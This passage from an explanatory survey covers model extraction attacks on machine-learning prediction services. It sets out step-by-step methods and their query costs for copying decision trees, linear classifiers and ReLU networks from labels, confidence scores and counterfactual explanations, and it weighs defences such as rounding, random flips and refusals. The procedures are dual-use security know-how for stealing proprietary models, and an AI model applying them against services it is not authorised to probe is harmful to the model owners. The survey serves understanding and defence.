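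| Trees of depth d | membership | polynomial in n and 2ᵈ | weighted sum of parities | guarantee lost |
| Trees with s leaves | both | about s²/4 equivalence and n²s²/8 membership queries | AND of DNF formulas | approximate copy |
| Trees of polynomial size, low uniform error | membership | time n^O(log log n) | tree | not covered |
| Trees with at most order n leaves, low error under any D | membership and random examples | NP-hard to match the target's size | tree | still NP-hard |

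As with the secret income cutoff, the broker can get an exact copy only if each feature has finitely many levels. It can then treat each possible threshold as a yes/no condition. This suits the decision-list methods, because they learn from whole applicants without having to construct any. With 40 features and 100 thresholds each, N rises from 81 to 8,001 for single conditions, and learning a list of ten rules takes at most about 160,000 counterexamples.

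The same conversion breaks the Fourier method, which sets the yes/no features independently at random and so can produce impossible applicants, such as one whose income is above $50,000 but not above $30,000. Writing each number in binary avoids impossible combinations but deepens the tree. With seven binary digits per feature, a tree of depth 5 can reach depth 35, and 2⁶ᵈ becomes 2²¹⁰. The leaf for a narrow range of incomes may also contain so few profiles that random queries never reach it.

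Bshouty's method for trees adapts better. The learner can move each numeric feature one level at a time towards the reference, so every profile it submits is possible. The argument about leaves still holds, and the limit on equivalence queries does not depend on the number of levels. For 100 leaves and 40 features with 100 levels each, the learner makes at most about 400 million membership queries, which would cost $40,000. Binary search along each feature would reduce the number of queries. Tests on sampled applicants may still miss a narrow range that few of them fall into.

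In *On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions*, Bshouty (2025) gives bounds for a related class, functions that combine d monotone rules in any way, on any finite lattice, which includes such grids of numeric levels. If the rules have t minimal approved profiles in total, the learner needs at most (t/d + 1)ᵈ equivalence queries. For two rules with 20 minimal profiles in total, the bounds are 121 equivalence queries and, on the 40-feature grid, about 19 million membership queries, which would cost $1,900.

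Attacks on commercial tree services avoided much of this work by using the confidence scores that came with the labels.

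## Interfaces that say more, or less, than the true label

A prediction service often returns each label with a *confidence score*, the model's estimate of how likely that label is. Four of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues surveyed in 2016 did so. A label is a single bit, while a score has many digits, so an attacker can learn far more from one answer. The seller can also reveal less by rounding its scores, flipping some labels at random or refusing to answer.

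### Solving for the weights

Suppose the lender replaces its tree with a *logistic regression*. This model multiplies each of the n features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and turns the total t into a probability of approval, p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). It approves the applicant if p is above one half, that is, if t is above 0. Anyone who sees p can recover t, because t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each value of p therefore gives the broker one linear equation in n + 1 unknowns, the n weights and β.

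It takes n + 1 independent equations to get a single solution, since fewer leave infinitely many. The broker can submit the all-0 profile and then the n profiles with a single 1. If the all-0 profile scores 0.27, its total is −1, which is β. If the profile with only a salary scores 0.73, its total is 1, so the weight of a salary is 2. For 40 features, the attack takes 41 queries and costs less than half a cent at Amazon's old price.

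Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression for each of their two-class data sets this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them as one batch. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the size of the training set.

With more than two classes, the service returns a score for each class. The equations are no longer linear, but standard optimisation software can still solve them. One five-class model had 530 unknown parameters. The researchers copied it perfectly with 530 queries, and with half as many, their copy agreed with the original on over 99.9% of the test data.

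Undisclosed processing of the inputs did not stop the attack on Amazon's service. By default, the service replaced each numeric feature with yes/no features recording which range the value fell into. The attackers found the limits of these ranges by binary search, looking for values at which the score jumped, and then solved the equations. For a model of people's incomes, the attack took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents. Amazon made the attack easier by accepting incomplete inputs and treating missing features as 0, so the attackers could submit one feature at a time and get an equation with a single unknown weight.

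### Finding the boundary from labels

Without scores, the broker learns only which side of the boundary t = 0 a profile is on. Labels cannot reveal the scale of the weights, since doubling all of them along with β changes no label. The broker therefore needs only their ratios. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 how to find these when the features are real numbers, using *line searches* that close in on the boundary. A simple version works as follows:

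1. Start from a rejected profile and change its features one at a time to those of an approved profile. At some feature, say income, the label changes. Search between the two values of that feature, halving the interval with each query, until the profile is almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Raise another feature by one unit and search along income for the boundary again. If income has to fall by r to get back there, the other feature's weight is r times that of income.
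3. Return to the profile from step 1 and repeat step 2 for each remaining feature.

The number of queries depends on how much the weights can differ. If every ratio is either 0 or between 2⁻²⁰ and 2²⁰ in size, the broker can find whether r is positive, negative or 0 with one or two queries. It needs another six to find the nearest power of two below the size of r, and 20 more to locate r to about one part in a million, which makes about 28 queries for each of the 39 ratios. Finding the starting profile may take another 100, because any error in it carries over to every ratio. The total is roughly 1,200 queries, or 12 cents, compared with 41 queries if the broker has the scores.

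*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) gives Lowd and Meek's bound as order log(1/ε) + size(c), where ε is the relative error and each weight is either 0 or between 2⁻ᶜ and 2ᶜ in magnitude. This must be the number of queries per weight, because each label supplies only one bit and every weight has its own digits to determine. Tramèr and colleagues measured about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, which is 50 per parameter. Later algorithms use fewer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 queries for a model with 64 features, choosing each query to rule out as many of the remaining candidate models as possible.

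Line searches are impossible with yes/no features, such as having a guarantor, because there are no intermediate values to test. A rule that approves a single secret profile of n such features is a linear classifier that gives one point for each matching feature and requires n points. Without line searches, copying this rule from labels alone can take about 1.1 trillion queries for 40 features. If the lender computes the same rule as a logistic regression and returns precise scores, 41 queries are enough.

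An approximate copy takes few queries even without line searches. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a model on the labels collected so far, queried the inputs whose predicted labels were least certain, and retrained the model. After an average of 827 queries, the copy matched the target on more than 99% of tested inputs. The results were about as good when the service itself converted categories into yes/no features.

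A broker limited to real applicants can also infer some labels without buying them. If a lender using a linear classifier rejects an applicant earning $30,000 and approves an otherwise identical one earning $50,000, it must also reject any otherwise identical applicant earning less than $30,000. Otto and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of features and any set of answered queries. A label is certain if every linear classifier that fits the answers so far gives it, and the broker can check this efficiently with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

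### Scores that identify leaves

A decision tree's score does not vary smoothly with the input, so the broker has no equations to solve. But all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score, because the service computes it from the training records at that leaf. If no two leaves share both a label and a score, each answer identifies the leaf. The *path-finding attack* of Tramèr and colleagues uses this to copy the tree. For yes/no features, it works as follows:

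1. Query any profile and note the answer.
2. Change each feature of the profile in turn and query the result. If the answer stays the same, the path to this leaf does not test that feature. If the answer changes, the path does test it, and the changed profile has reached another leaf.
3. Repeat step 2 from one profile in each newly found leaf.

Here is the attack on the lender's four-leaf tree, with a made-up score for each leaf. The three bits again stand for a missed payment, a guarantor and a salary.

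| Profile | Answer | Payment bit changed | Guarantor bit changed | Salary bit changed | Path to the leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111 | approve, 0.81 | approve, 0.95 | reject, 0.93 | approve, 0.81 | missed payment, guarantor |
| 011 | approve, 0.95 | approve, 0.81 | approve, 0.95 | reject, 0.77 | no missed payment, salary |
| 101 | reject, 0.93 | approve, 0.95 | approve, 0.81 | reject, 0.93 | missed payment, no guarantor |
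| 010 | reject, 0.77 | approve, 0.81 | reject, 0.77 | approve, 0.95 | no missed payment, no salary |

The first change shows why the score is useful. The label stays "approve", so a broker who received only labels would have seen no difference between 111 and 011.

The attack finds every leaf. Suppose it missed a leaf M, and let L be the found leaf whose path shares the most nodes with M's path. In step 2, the attacker changed the feature tested at the node where the two paths split. The changed profile reached a leaf that shares more of M's path than L does, which contradicts the choice of L.

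For a tree with s leaves and n features, the attack makes at most sn + 1 queries. With 100 leaves and 40 features, that is 4,001 queries, or 40 cents. Bshouty's method, which uses only labels, may need about two million membership queries, plus equivalence queries. The tree that approves a single secret profile has 41 leaves, so copying it takes at most 1,641 queries. The score changes whenever the broker corrects the feature that caused the rejection, so the broker can find the profile one feature at a time.

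The attack needs a binary search to find each threshold on a numeric feature, which takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on public trees trained by users of the BigML service. They ran the trees locally and kept only the information that BigML's interface would have returned. The table gives results for four of the trees, with agreement measured on uniformly drawn inputs.

| Tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, complete inputs | Agreement | Queries, incomplete inputs | Agreement |
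| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Happiness, from a survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.61% | 2,752 | 99.65% |
| Importance of an email | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.90% | 4,081 | 99.99% |
| How a person likes steak | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 86.40% | 4,013 | 100% |

The steak tree has 193 leaves but only 28 different combinations of label and score, which the attack uses to identify leaves. When a changed profile reaches another leaf with the same combination, the attacker misses the test that separates the two leaves and may never explore what lies beyond it. As a result, the attack stopped early, after few queries, and produced an incomplete copy of the tree.

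Incomplete inputs solved this problem for the steak tree. If an input lacked the feature that a node tests, BigML stopped there and returned the node's prediction and score, and the name of the missing feature. An attacker could submit an empty input to learn which feature the root tests, then supply values for that feature and continue down the tree level by level. This avoided most queries about features that a path does not test. At BigML's lowest price of $0.10 per 1,000 queries, extracting the tax tree would have cost about $3 with incomplete inputs and $10 without them.

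### Nearest counterfactuals

Many lenders have to explain their rejections. A *counterfactual explanation* shows the applicant a similar profile that would have received the other label. The strictest kind gives the nearest such profile. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal study an interface that also lets the attacker choose a region R. For an input x in R, the interface returns the nearest input in R with a different label, or reports that there is none.

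Such a request is an equivalence query for the hypothesis "every input in R has the same label as x". The answer "none" confirms the hypothesis, and any other answer is a counterexample.

The definition allows R to be any set of inputs, so the broker can test other hypotheses too. To test a hypothesis h, it takes R to be all the profiles that h approves and requests the label of one of them. If the lender rejects that profile, the broker has a counterexample. If not, the broker requests the nearest rejected profile in R. It then repeats this for the profiles that h rejects. Two labels and two counterfactuals are therefore enough to replace an equivalence query, and exact learning algorithms that need both kinds of query would run unchanged. A real interface would more plausibly accept simple limits, such as keeping the applicant's age the same.

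The *Tree Reconstruction Attack* of Khouna and colleagues needs only regions that set a range for each feature:

1. Start with the region of all inputs.
2. Take the centre of a region, buy its label and request the nearest counterfactual within the region.
3. If there is none, give the whole region that label.
4. Otherwise, see which feature the counterfactual changed. Its new value is a threshold of the target, so split the region there and return to step 2 for each part.

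Suppose the lender approves applicants with an income above 40 and debts of at most 30, both in thousands of dollars and both between 0 and 100.

| Region | Centre (income, debts) | Label | Nearest counterfactual | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| everyone | (50, 50) | reject | (50, 30) | split at debts of 30 |
| debts above 30 | (50, 65) | reject | none | reject this region |
| debts up to 30 | (50, 15) | approve | (40, 15) | split at an income of 40 |
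| debts up to 30, income up to 40 | (20, 15) | reject | none | reject this region |
| debts up to 30, income above 40 | (70, 15) | approve | none | approve this region |

The broker finds both thresholds exactly, with five counterfactuals and five labels. A binary search would only have narrowed them down.

To bound the number of requests, let tᵢ be the number of different thresholds that the target uses for feature i. The attacker splits regions only at these thresholds, so it ends with at most (t₁ + 1)(t₂ + 1)⋯(tₙ + 1) regions. Each request either splits a region or completes one. Ending with K regions takes K − 1 splits and K completions, so the attacker makes 2K − 1 requests.

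*From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives the worst-case number of requests as of order t₁t₂⋯, the product of the numbers of thresholds for the features that the tree tests. This is a fair summary for a few features with many thresholds, but it omits a factor of up to 2ᵖ⁺¹ for p features. With 40 yes/no features, which have one threshold each, the product is 1, but the actual limit is 2.2 trillion requests, twice the number of profiles.

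### The competitive ratio

Some targets require many requests no matter who makes them, so the worst case alone does not show how efficient the attack is. Khouna and colleagues therefore compare the attacker with someone who already knows the target and only has to prove that a copy is correct. The *competitive ratio* is the attacker's number of requests divided by the number that person needs, maximized over all targets.

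With two features and three thresholds each, the worst target for the attacker is a tree with a single long branch, which has six tests and seven leaves. The rival needs one request for each test and each leaf, 13 in total. The attacker may first find the three thresholds of the feature that the tree tests last. These cut the space into four strips, and the attacker has to find the other feature's three thresholds again in every strip. This takes 3 + 4 × 3 = 15 splits and leaves 16 regions to complete, for a total of 31 requests. The competitive ratio is 31/13, or about 2.4.

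Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that keeps splitting regions in this way can guarantee a better ratio, whichever point it queries in each region. But the ratio grows quickly with the number of features, and is above 34,000 for ten features with three thresholds each.

The attack did much better than this in experiments. It copied *random forests*, models that take a vote among many trees. The forests were trained to predict whether offenders would be arrested again. Copying a forest with 100 trees and about 6,900 nodes in total took 130 queries on average. But the data set had only five features, three of them yes/no, so there were few possible regions. On single trees, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. Its advantage was smaller for large trees trained on the data sets with the most features, which fits the theory.

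These numbers are not comparable with counts of label queries, because the answer "none" settles the label of every input in a region, which could take trillions of labels to check one by one. A single request from any rejected profile would reveal the lender's secret profile. The server also has to do much more work to answer. In the experiments, an optimisation program with full access to the target searched for each counterfactual. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that such programs have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, so a service that offers exact explanations is at least technically plausible.

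### One counterfactual for a linear classifier

Otto and colleagues show that a single counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear classifier with real-valued features. If the lender uses Euclidean distance, the shortest path from a profile to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, as is the weight vector. If the lender tells an applicant with features (3, 1) that the nearest approved profile is (5, 2), the difference is (2, 1), so the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The profile (5, 2) lies on the boundary, where 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 12, so the lender approves applicants for whom twice the first feature plus the second is at least 12.

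The same holds for any distance measure without sharp corners. If the lender instead measures distance by adding up the changes in all the features, the nearest counterfactual may change only the feature with the largest weight, because that reaches the boundary with the smallest total change. This gives the broker a point on the boundary but no ratios between the other weights. Otto and colleagues prove that n + 1 counterfactuals are enough in such cases, or 41 for 40 features.

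Some lenders might prefer *robust counterfactuals*, which lie far enough past the boundary that a small later change in the profile would not reverse the decision. According to Otto and colleagues, the attacker then needs one extra label per counterfactual. Their results assume that the classifier takes any combination of real numbers as input and that each counterfactual is exactly the nearest one.

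### Rounded scores

A seller that wants to keep reporting scores can round them. If the lender gives two decimal places, a reported score of 0.50 could be anything from 0.495 to 0.505, which leaves an error of at most 0.02 in the total t. At a reported 0.99, t could be anything from 4.2 to 5.3. An attacker should therefore prefer inputs with scores near one half, and it can send more than n + 1 queries to average out the errors. Rounding to a whole number leaves only the label, and line searches still work with labels.

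Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attacks. Two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks using only labels. Rounding protected most of the classification trees better, because it gives more leaves the same identifier. Three or four places severely weakened the attack on these trees. On the other two trees, including the one for tax records, the attack was as successful as before until the scores had only two decimal places.

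### Random flips and repetition

Suppose the lender returns only labels and flips each one with probability ρ, drawing a new random number every time. The broker can then query the same profile k times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, implies that the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2k(½ − ρ)²).

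For ρ = 20% and k = 64, this is e^(−11.52), or just under one in 100,000. An attack that needs 1,000 correct labels therefore fails with probability at most 1%. The table shows how many queries such an attack needs at different flip rates.

| Labels flipped | Repeats per query | Total queries | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1,000 | $0.10 |
| 5% | 29 | 29,000 | $2.90 |
| 20% | 64 | 64,000 | $6.40 |
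| 40% | 576 | 576,000 | $57.60 |
| 45% | 2,303 | 2,303,000 | $230.30 |

The number of repeats per query grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. If the attack needs a million correct labels at a flip rate of 20%, 103 repeats per query are enough. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove more generally that any attack that works with true labels also works with random flips, but needs more queries by a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on ρ. This defence also hurts honest customers, who get one wrong answer in five at a flip rate of 20% unless they pay for repeats too.

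For some classes, other algorithms need fewer queries than repetition does. For the linear classifier with 64 features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a method designed for noisy labels. At a flip rate of 40%, the method needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65. Repeating each of the original 900 queries enough times to reduce the risk of failure to 1% would take about 514,000 queries.

Repeating a query and taking the majority vote works only if the true label is the more likely answer for every input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that deliberately comes close to violating this condition. The server learns a family of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one to answer each query. Customers rarely notice, because the classifiers agree on most inputs, but they disagree near the boundary, where line searches make most of their queries. The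 attacks that had efficiently chosen their own inputs failed to recover the model, while a simpler method that learned from random examples succeeded.

### Noise that never changes

The lender can defeat repetition by computing each flip from the profile with a secret key. The same profile then always gets the same answer, right or wrong, so asking 64 times reveals no more than asking once. If the flips look random to anyone without the key, copying the interface's answers exactly would require the full table.

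But the broker wants the rule behind the answers, so it can often query variations of a profile instead of repeating the same one. The lender's four-leaf tree ignores 37 of its 40 features. Once the broker knows which three matter, it can change the others at random. Each new profile has the same true label, but a separate chance of having that label flipped. A majority vote over 64 such profiles works as well as 64 repeats did against fresh noise. The secret profile has no such variations, so if the lender flips its label, no number of membership queries can reveal it.

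Permanent errors are also harder on honest customers. An applicant whose profile gets the wrong label will get it every time, and the lender would struggle to defend that decision on appeal.

### Refusals and deliberate lies

If the lender refuses half of all queries at random, and decides afresh each time, the broker needs two attempts per label on average. Permanent refusals are harder to work around. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (Angluin and Slonim, 1994) describes a monotone learner that still works if its equivalence queries get true answers and the share of missing labels stays below a fixed limit that is less than 100%. If the lender does not say whether it would approve a profile with one feature removed, the learner can try removing another feature, or two at once. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, which helps explain why this learner needs on the order of n times as many queries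 as the original.

The lender may also choose which membership queries to refuse or answer falsely. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Krikis, Sloan and Turán (1997) prove that monotone DNF formulas remain learnable with either kind of interference, in time that also depends polynomially on the amount of interference. Equivalence queries must still get true answers.

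They also prove a general theorem about classes in which adding a few exceptions to a rule makes its description only moderately longer. If a learner can identify such a class with both kinds of query, it can still do so when some of the answers to membership queries are false. Decision trees are such a class, since a tree can give one profile a different label by adding at most n leaves. Finite automata are another.

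The learner can treat the lies as part of the target. If the lender always lies about the same ℓ profiles, its answers match a larger tree, which the learner tries to identify. Whenever an equivalence query returns a counterexample, the learner also makes a membership query on it. If the lender's answer agrees with the counterexample's label, learning continues as usual. If not, the learner has caught a lie, so it records the true label and restarts. This can happen at most ℓ times. For a target with 100 leaves, 40 features and ten lies, the larger tree has at most 500 leaves, and the learner starts at most 11 times, counting the first.

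The broker can't expose lies in this way, because it has no true equivalence queries. When it tests its copy on a sample of applicants, the labels come from the same lender and contain the same lies. At best, it can copy the lender's answers, lies included. That is enough if the lender lies about only a few profiles, since the copy is wrong only on those. To stop the broker, the lender would have to lie about many profiles and so mislead many of its own customers.

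### L\* on noisy filters

A single false label can make L\* add a state that the filter doesn't have, because two rows of the observation table that should be the same may then differ. With an error rate of 1%, the 11 strings in the final table for the "ab" filter include a false label about 10% of the time. The 2.6 million queries for a filter with 100 states and 256 symbols would return about 26,000 false labels.

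Khmelnitsky (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, tested whether L\*, using random samples in place of equivalence queries, could learn from a noisy version of an automaton and produce one closer to the original than the noisy version was. The noisy versions either inverted the labels of a few random strings, misread a few letters before classifying a string, or combined the automaton's answers with those of a machine that can count. L\* did well when the noise came from a random process but poorly when the noise was structured.

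Khmelnitsky also found that random noise almost surely produces a set of strings that no computer program can list. No finite automaton can match such a set, so an exact learner would never finish. A learner that accepts a small error can stop before it has added states for all the false labels, which probably explains why its copy can be more accurate than the answers it learned from.

A later version of the study, *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023), reports that L\* can also remove abnormal behaviour from a device if that behaviour follows a regular pattern. An attacker looking for a way past a web filter would not want this, because a back door that opens for a secret password is also a regular pattern and could be missing from the copy.

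## Neural networks as the concept class

Most of the concept classes so far were finite once the attacker fixed the number of features or states. Neural networks have real-valued weights and usually real-valued inputs, so there are infinitely many candidates. For this reason, an attacker cannot copy some very small networks exactly. But an attacker who receives numerical outputs can often copy much larger networks with a few queries per weight.

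The results below concern *ReLU networks*. Each hidden neuron computes z, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The neuron is active when z is positive. Each hidden layer feeds the next, and the last layer adds up its inputs into one or more scores, called logits.

### Queries and copies

A *value query* returns the network's real-valued output on an input the learner chooses. A membership query returns only the label, for example whether the output is above 0 or which of ten logits is the largest. Most theorems about networks assume value queries with unlimited precision, which no service offers.

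The table of all labels is infeasible for neural networks. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels per pixel. If the inputs are real numbers, no table can hold them all.

The learner can't hope to recover the original weights either. Besides the rescaling described earlier, Jagielski and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons within a layer or adding a neuron that never contributes leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁵⁰⁷ orderings. Exact learning therefore means finding any network with the same outputs, in practice up to rounding errors.

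### A network that is almost always zero

Jagielski and colleagues prove that value queries don't help in the worst case. If each feature can take p values, some networks with 3k neurons in their first hidden layer take on the order of pᵏ value queries to copy exactly.

These networks consist of *tents*, each made of three neurons. For a pixel of brightness x and a secret level v, both whole numbers,

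tent(x) = ReLU(x − v + 1) − 2 ReLU(x − v) + ReLU(x − v − 1).

This is 1 if x = v and 0 at every other level. Below v all three neurons are inactive, and above v their contributions cancel. The network computes one tent for each of k pixels, adds them up, subtracts k − 1 and applies a final ReLU. It outputs 1 if all k pixels are at their secret levels and 0 otherwise. (The formula in the paper makes the tents half as high, which for k ≥ 2 would give 0 everywhere, but doubling them repairs the proof.)

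Each answer of 0 rules out only one of the pᵏ combinations, as with the lender's secret profile. For p = 256 and k = 4, there are 4,294,967,296 combinations, so copying this network of 13 neurons could cost about $430,000 at Amazon's old price. A fifth pixel would raise that to $110 million.

The final ReLU makes the value query useless. In the logistic regression that approved a single profile, the score rose with each matching feature, but here the ReLU replaces these partial scores with 0. As before, an approximate copy that always outputs 0 can be built without any queries.

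The bound applies only to attackers restricted to inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues cite an attack in which Batina and colleagues recovered a network by measuring the power a microprocessor drew while running it.

### Comparing two known networks

Comparing two networks is NP-hard even for someone who has the weights of both. Jagielski and colleagues prove this by a reduction from *subset sum*, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

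The first network always outputs 0. The second has one yes/no feature for each number in the list and uses the numbers as weights, so its weighted sum is the total of the numbers whose features are "yes". A tent function centred on T then outputs 1 if this sum equals T and 0 otherwise. The two networks are therefore equivalent exactly when no subset of the list adds up to T.

For the numbers 7, 11, 18 and 24 with T = 36, the networks differ on the input 1110, because 7 + 11 + 18 = 36. If T = 37, no subset adds up to T, so the networks are equivalent. A list of 100 numbers has about 10³⁰ subsets, and no known method is fast on every list. The hard lists contain numbers with many digits, since for small numbers a table of reachable totals gives the answer quickly.

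Any attack that efficiently finds exact copies must therefore assume that its target is not one of these networks.

### Learners that use only averages

Most attackers train a copy on labels from the target model rather than solve for its weights. Jagielski and colleagues report a theorem by Das, Gollapudi and colleagues that limits many such learners. It applies to *statistical-query* learners, which use labelled data only through averages that may be slightly off. These include principal component analysis and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, in which each step follows an average over a batch of examples. For networks with random weights and yes/no inputs and outputs, the number of samples such a learner needs grows exponentially with the network's depth.

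Individual labels can contain information that is lost in averages. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of n features. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so under uniform sampling a guess's average accuracy shows only whether the guess is correct. A learner that treats each label as a linear equation modulo 2 can solve for the subset with little more than n examples.

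The theorem doesn't cover learners that solve equations, and it concerns networks with random weights rather than trained ones. Gradient descent copied the trained Fashion-MNIST network described earlier fairly well, though not perfectly.

### Reading weights from kinks

A ReLU network's output changes linearly with its input until some neuron switches between active and inactive. At that point the slope changes, and the size of the change depends on that neuron's weights. Take a network with two features and two neurons:

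F(x, y) = ReLU(2x + y − 4) − ReLU(x − y − 3).

The attacker keeps y at 0 and increases x. At any point, three value queries are enough to measure the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. One query is at the point itself, and the other two are a small step away, one along x and one along y.

| Stretch of the line y = 0 | Active neurons | Gradient (x, y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
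| x below 2 | none | (0, 0) |
| x from 2 to 3 | first | (2, 1) |
| x above 3 | both | (1, 2) |

At x = 2 the gradient changes by (2, 1), the first neuron's weights. The neuron's weighted inputs and bias must sum to 0 at this kink, so its bias is −4. At x = 3 the gradient changes by (−1, 1), which is the second neuron's weights, (1, −1), multiplied by its output weight, −1.

The attacker finds kinks by binary search. It compares the linear formula at an interval's midpoint with those at the ends and continues in a half whose endpoints have different formulas. Once it knows the straight pieces on either side of a kink, it can locate the kink by extending them until they meet.

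A kink doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. Replacing ReLU(x − y − 3) with ReLU(−x + y + 3) produces the same change of gradient at the same place. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, get around this with the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. A wrong guess about the side changes the output only by a linear function, so they add one linear term to the copy, which corrects all the wrong guesses together. (Their "membership queries" return exact outputs and are value queries in the terms used here.)

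For a network with n features and one hidden layer of h neurons, the method needs on the order of nh queries, plus a binary search for each neuron. With 784 pixels and 128 neurons, measuring the gradient on both sides of every kink takes about 201,000 queries, or about two per weight, and costs $20.

Jagielski and colleagues used the same principle in a practical attack, which needed outputs in double precision (about 16 significant digits). Their copies of networks with one hidden layer agreed with the originals on every test image, and adversarial examples made for the copies always fooled the originals too. But adding noise to the scores, withholding some of them or returning only labels defeats the attack.

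### Kinks that are too close together

*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) describes a network on which binary search fails. The network has a single feature and outputs 0 except for a tent-shaped bump on an interval of width w. The slope is 0 at both ends of the search range and usually at the midpoint too, so the attacker can't tell which half contains the bump. The attacker has to try on the order of 1/w points. Since w can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of value queries guarantees an exact copy, even of this three-neuron network.

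Chen and colleagues aim for an approximate copy instead. If a tent's sides have a slope of 1, a tent of width 0.01 is only 0.005 high, and leaving it out of the copy adds less than one ten-millionth to the average squared error. Their algorithm works for every network with one hidden layer:

1. Draw a random line through the space of inputs and cut it into short intervals of equal length.
2. Measure the gradient at the middle of each interval. Differences between these gradients give a list of candidate neurons.
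3. Use linear regression to find the combination of candidates that best reproduces the target's outputs.

The proof shows that neurons whose kinks lie close together on a random line are nearly duplicates, so a much smaller group can replace them. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the number of neurons, the limits on the weights and biases, and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted average squared error. The limits on the weights are essential because large weights can produce a narrow spike in the network's output that is tall enough to affect the error significantly.

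This guarantee has two weaknesses for a thief. It averages the error over normally distributed inputs, which real applicants or pictures may not resemble. It also bounds the squared error, which can be small even when fidelity is low. If many applicants have outputs close to the approval threshold, a small error can change many labels. Still, no one has proved as strong a guarantee for learners without queries, and Chen and colleagues cite several lower bounds which suggest that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve it from random examples.

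Daniely and Granot get exact copies by excluding tents. They require the network to be in *general position*, which means, among other things, that the straight pieces along each axis have some minimum length and that no two pieces have the same linear formula. The second condition excludes tents because the flat stretches on either side of a tent both have the formula 0.

The paper calls this assumption mild because adding a random number of at most 2⁻ⁿ to each weight almost always produces a network that the algorithm can copy in polynomial time. But for n = 784, 2⁻ⁿ is about 10⁻²³⁶, and an attacker would need outputs with hundreds of digits to detect such a small change. The assumption is therefore mild only if queries return exact real numbers. A trained network may well be much further from the excluded cases, but the theorem doesn't establish how far.

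The same paper gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers. The attacker first works out which kinks belong to the first layer. Once it has recovered those neurons, it can treat the rest as a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are the first layer's outputs. This requires two further assumptions:

- The first layer has no more neurons than there are features, so that the attacker can choose inputs that produce the first-layer outputs it wants to test.
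- The output always responds to a small change in any first-layer neuron's output. For most weights this holds if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first.

The four-pixel network violates the second assumption because its last neuron is inactive on almost every picture, and when that neuron is inactive, nothing in the first layer affects the output.

### Following the decision boundary

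An attacker who sees only labels can detect only the *decision boundary*, where the label changes, and so misses most kinks. If two pictures on either side of a kink are both labelled "dog", the attacker can't tell that the slope has changed.

In 2024, Chen, Dong and colleagues showed how to recover some networks from labels with polynomially many queries, but their method took exponential time because it had to try every combination of guesses about the side on which each neuron was active. Their largest target had four neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, claimed the first attack that needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time. They presented it at Eurocrypt in 2025.

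They use the fact that the boundary is flat until a neuron switches, and then bends. Suppose the two-neuron network above approves an input if F is greater than 1. While only the first neuron is active, the boundary is the line 2x + y = 5. When the second is active too, the boundary is the line x + 2y = 2. The boundary bends at (8/3, −1/3), on the line x − y = 3 where the second neuron switches. Two such bends would determine that line, and therefore the neuron's weights up to a constant multiple.

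For larger networks, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and find a boundary point between them by binary search.
2. Move along the flat piece of boundary until it bends.
3. Measure the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend.
4. Group the bends that belong to the same neuron and solve for its weights.
5. Work out on which side the neuron is active. On that side, changes in its output reach later layers, so the neurons there tend to switch more often.
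6. After recovering a whole layer, repeat the process for the next one.

Carlini and colleagues report extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Trying every combination of the neurons' active sides would have taken about 2²⁵⁶ steps for a single layer.

A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. Measuring the boundary's direction takes one binary search per feature, and these pictures have 3,072 features. The attack on this network would need over 400 million labels, which would cost about $41,000 at Amazon's old price, assuming 40 queries per search, two directions per bend and only two bends per neuron. The attacker must also know the number of layers and neurons, and be able to submit any real-valued input with high precision.

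Carlini and colleagues note that the attack can't recover a neuron that has no influence on the decision boundary, and that someone could build a network to resist the attack. They consider such cases unlikely in normally trained networks.

### Neurons that almost never switch

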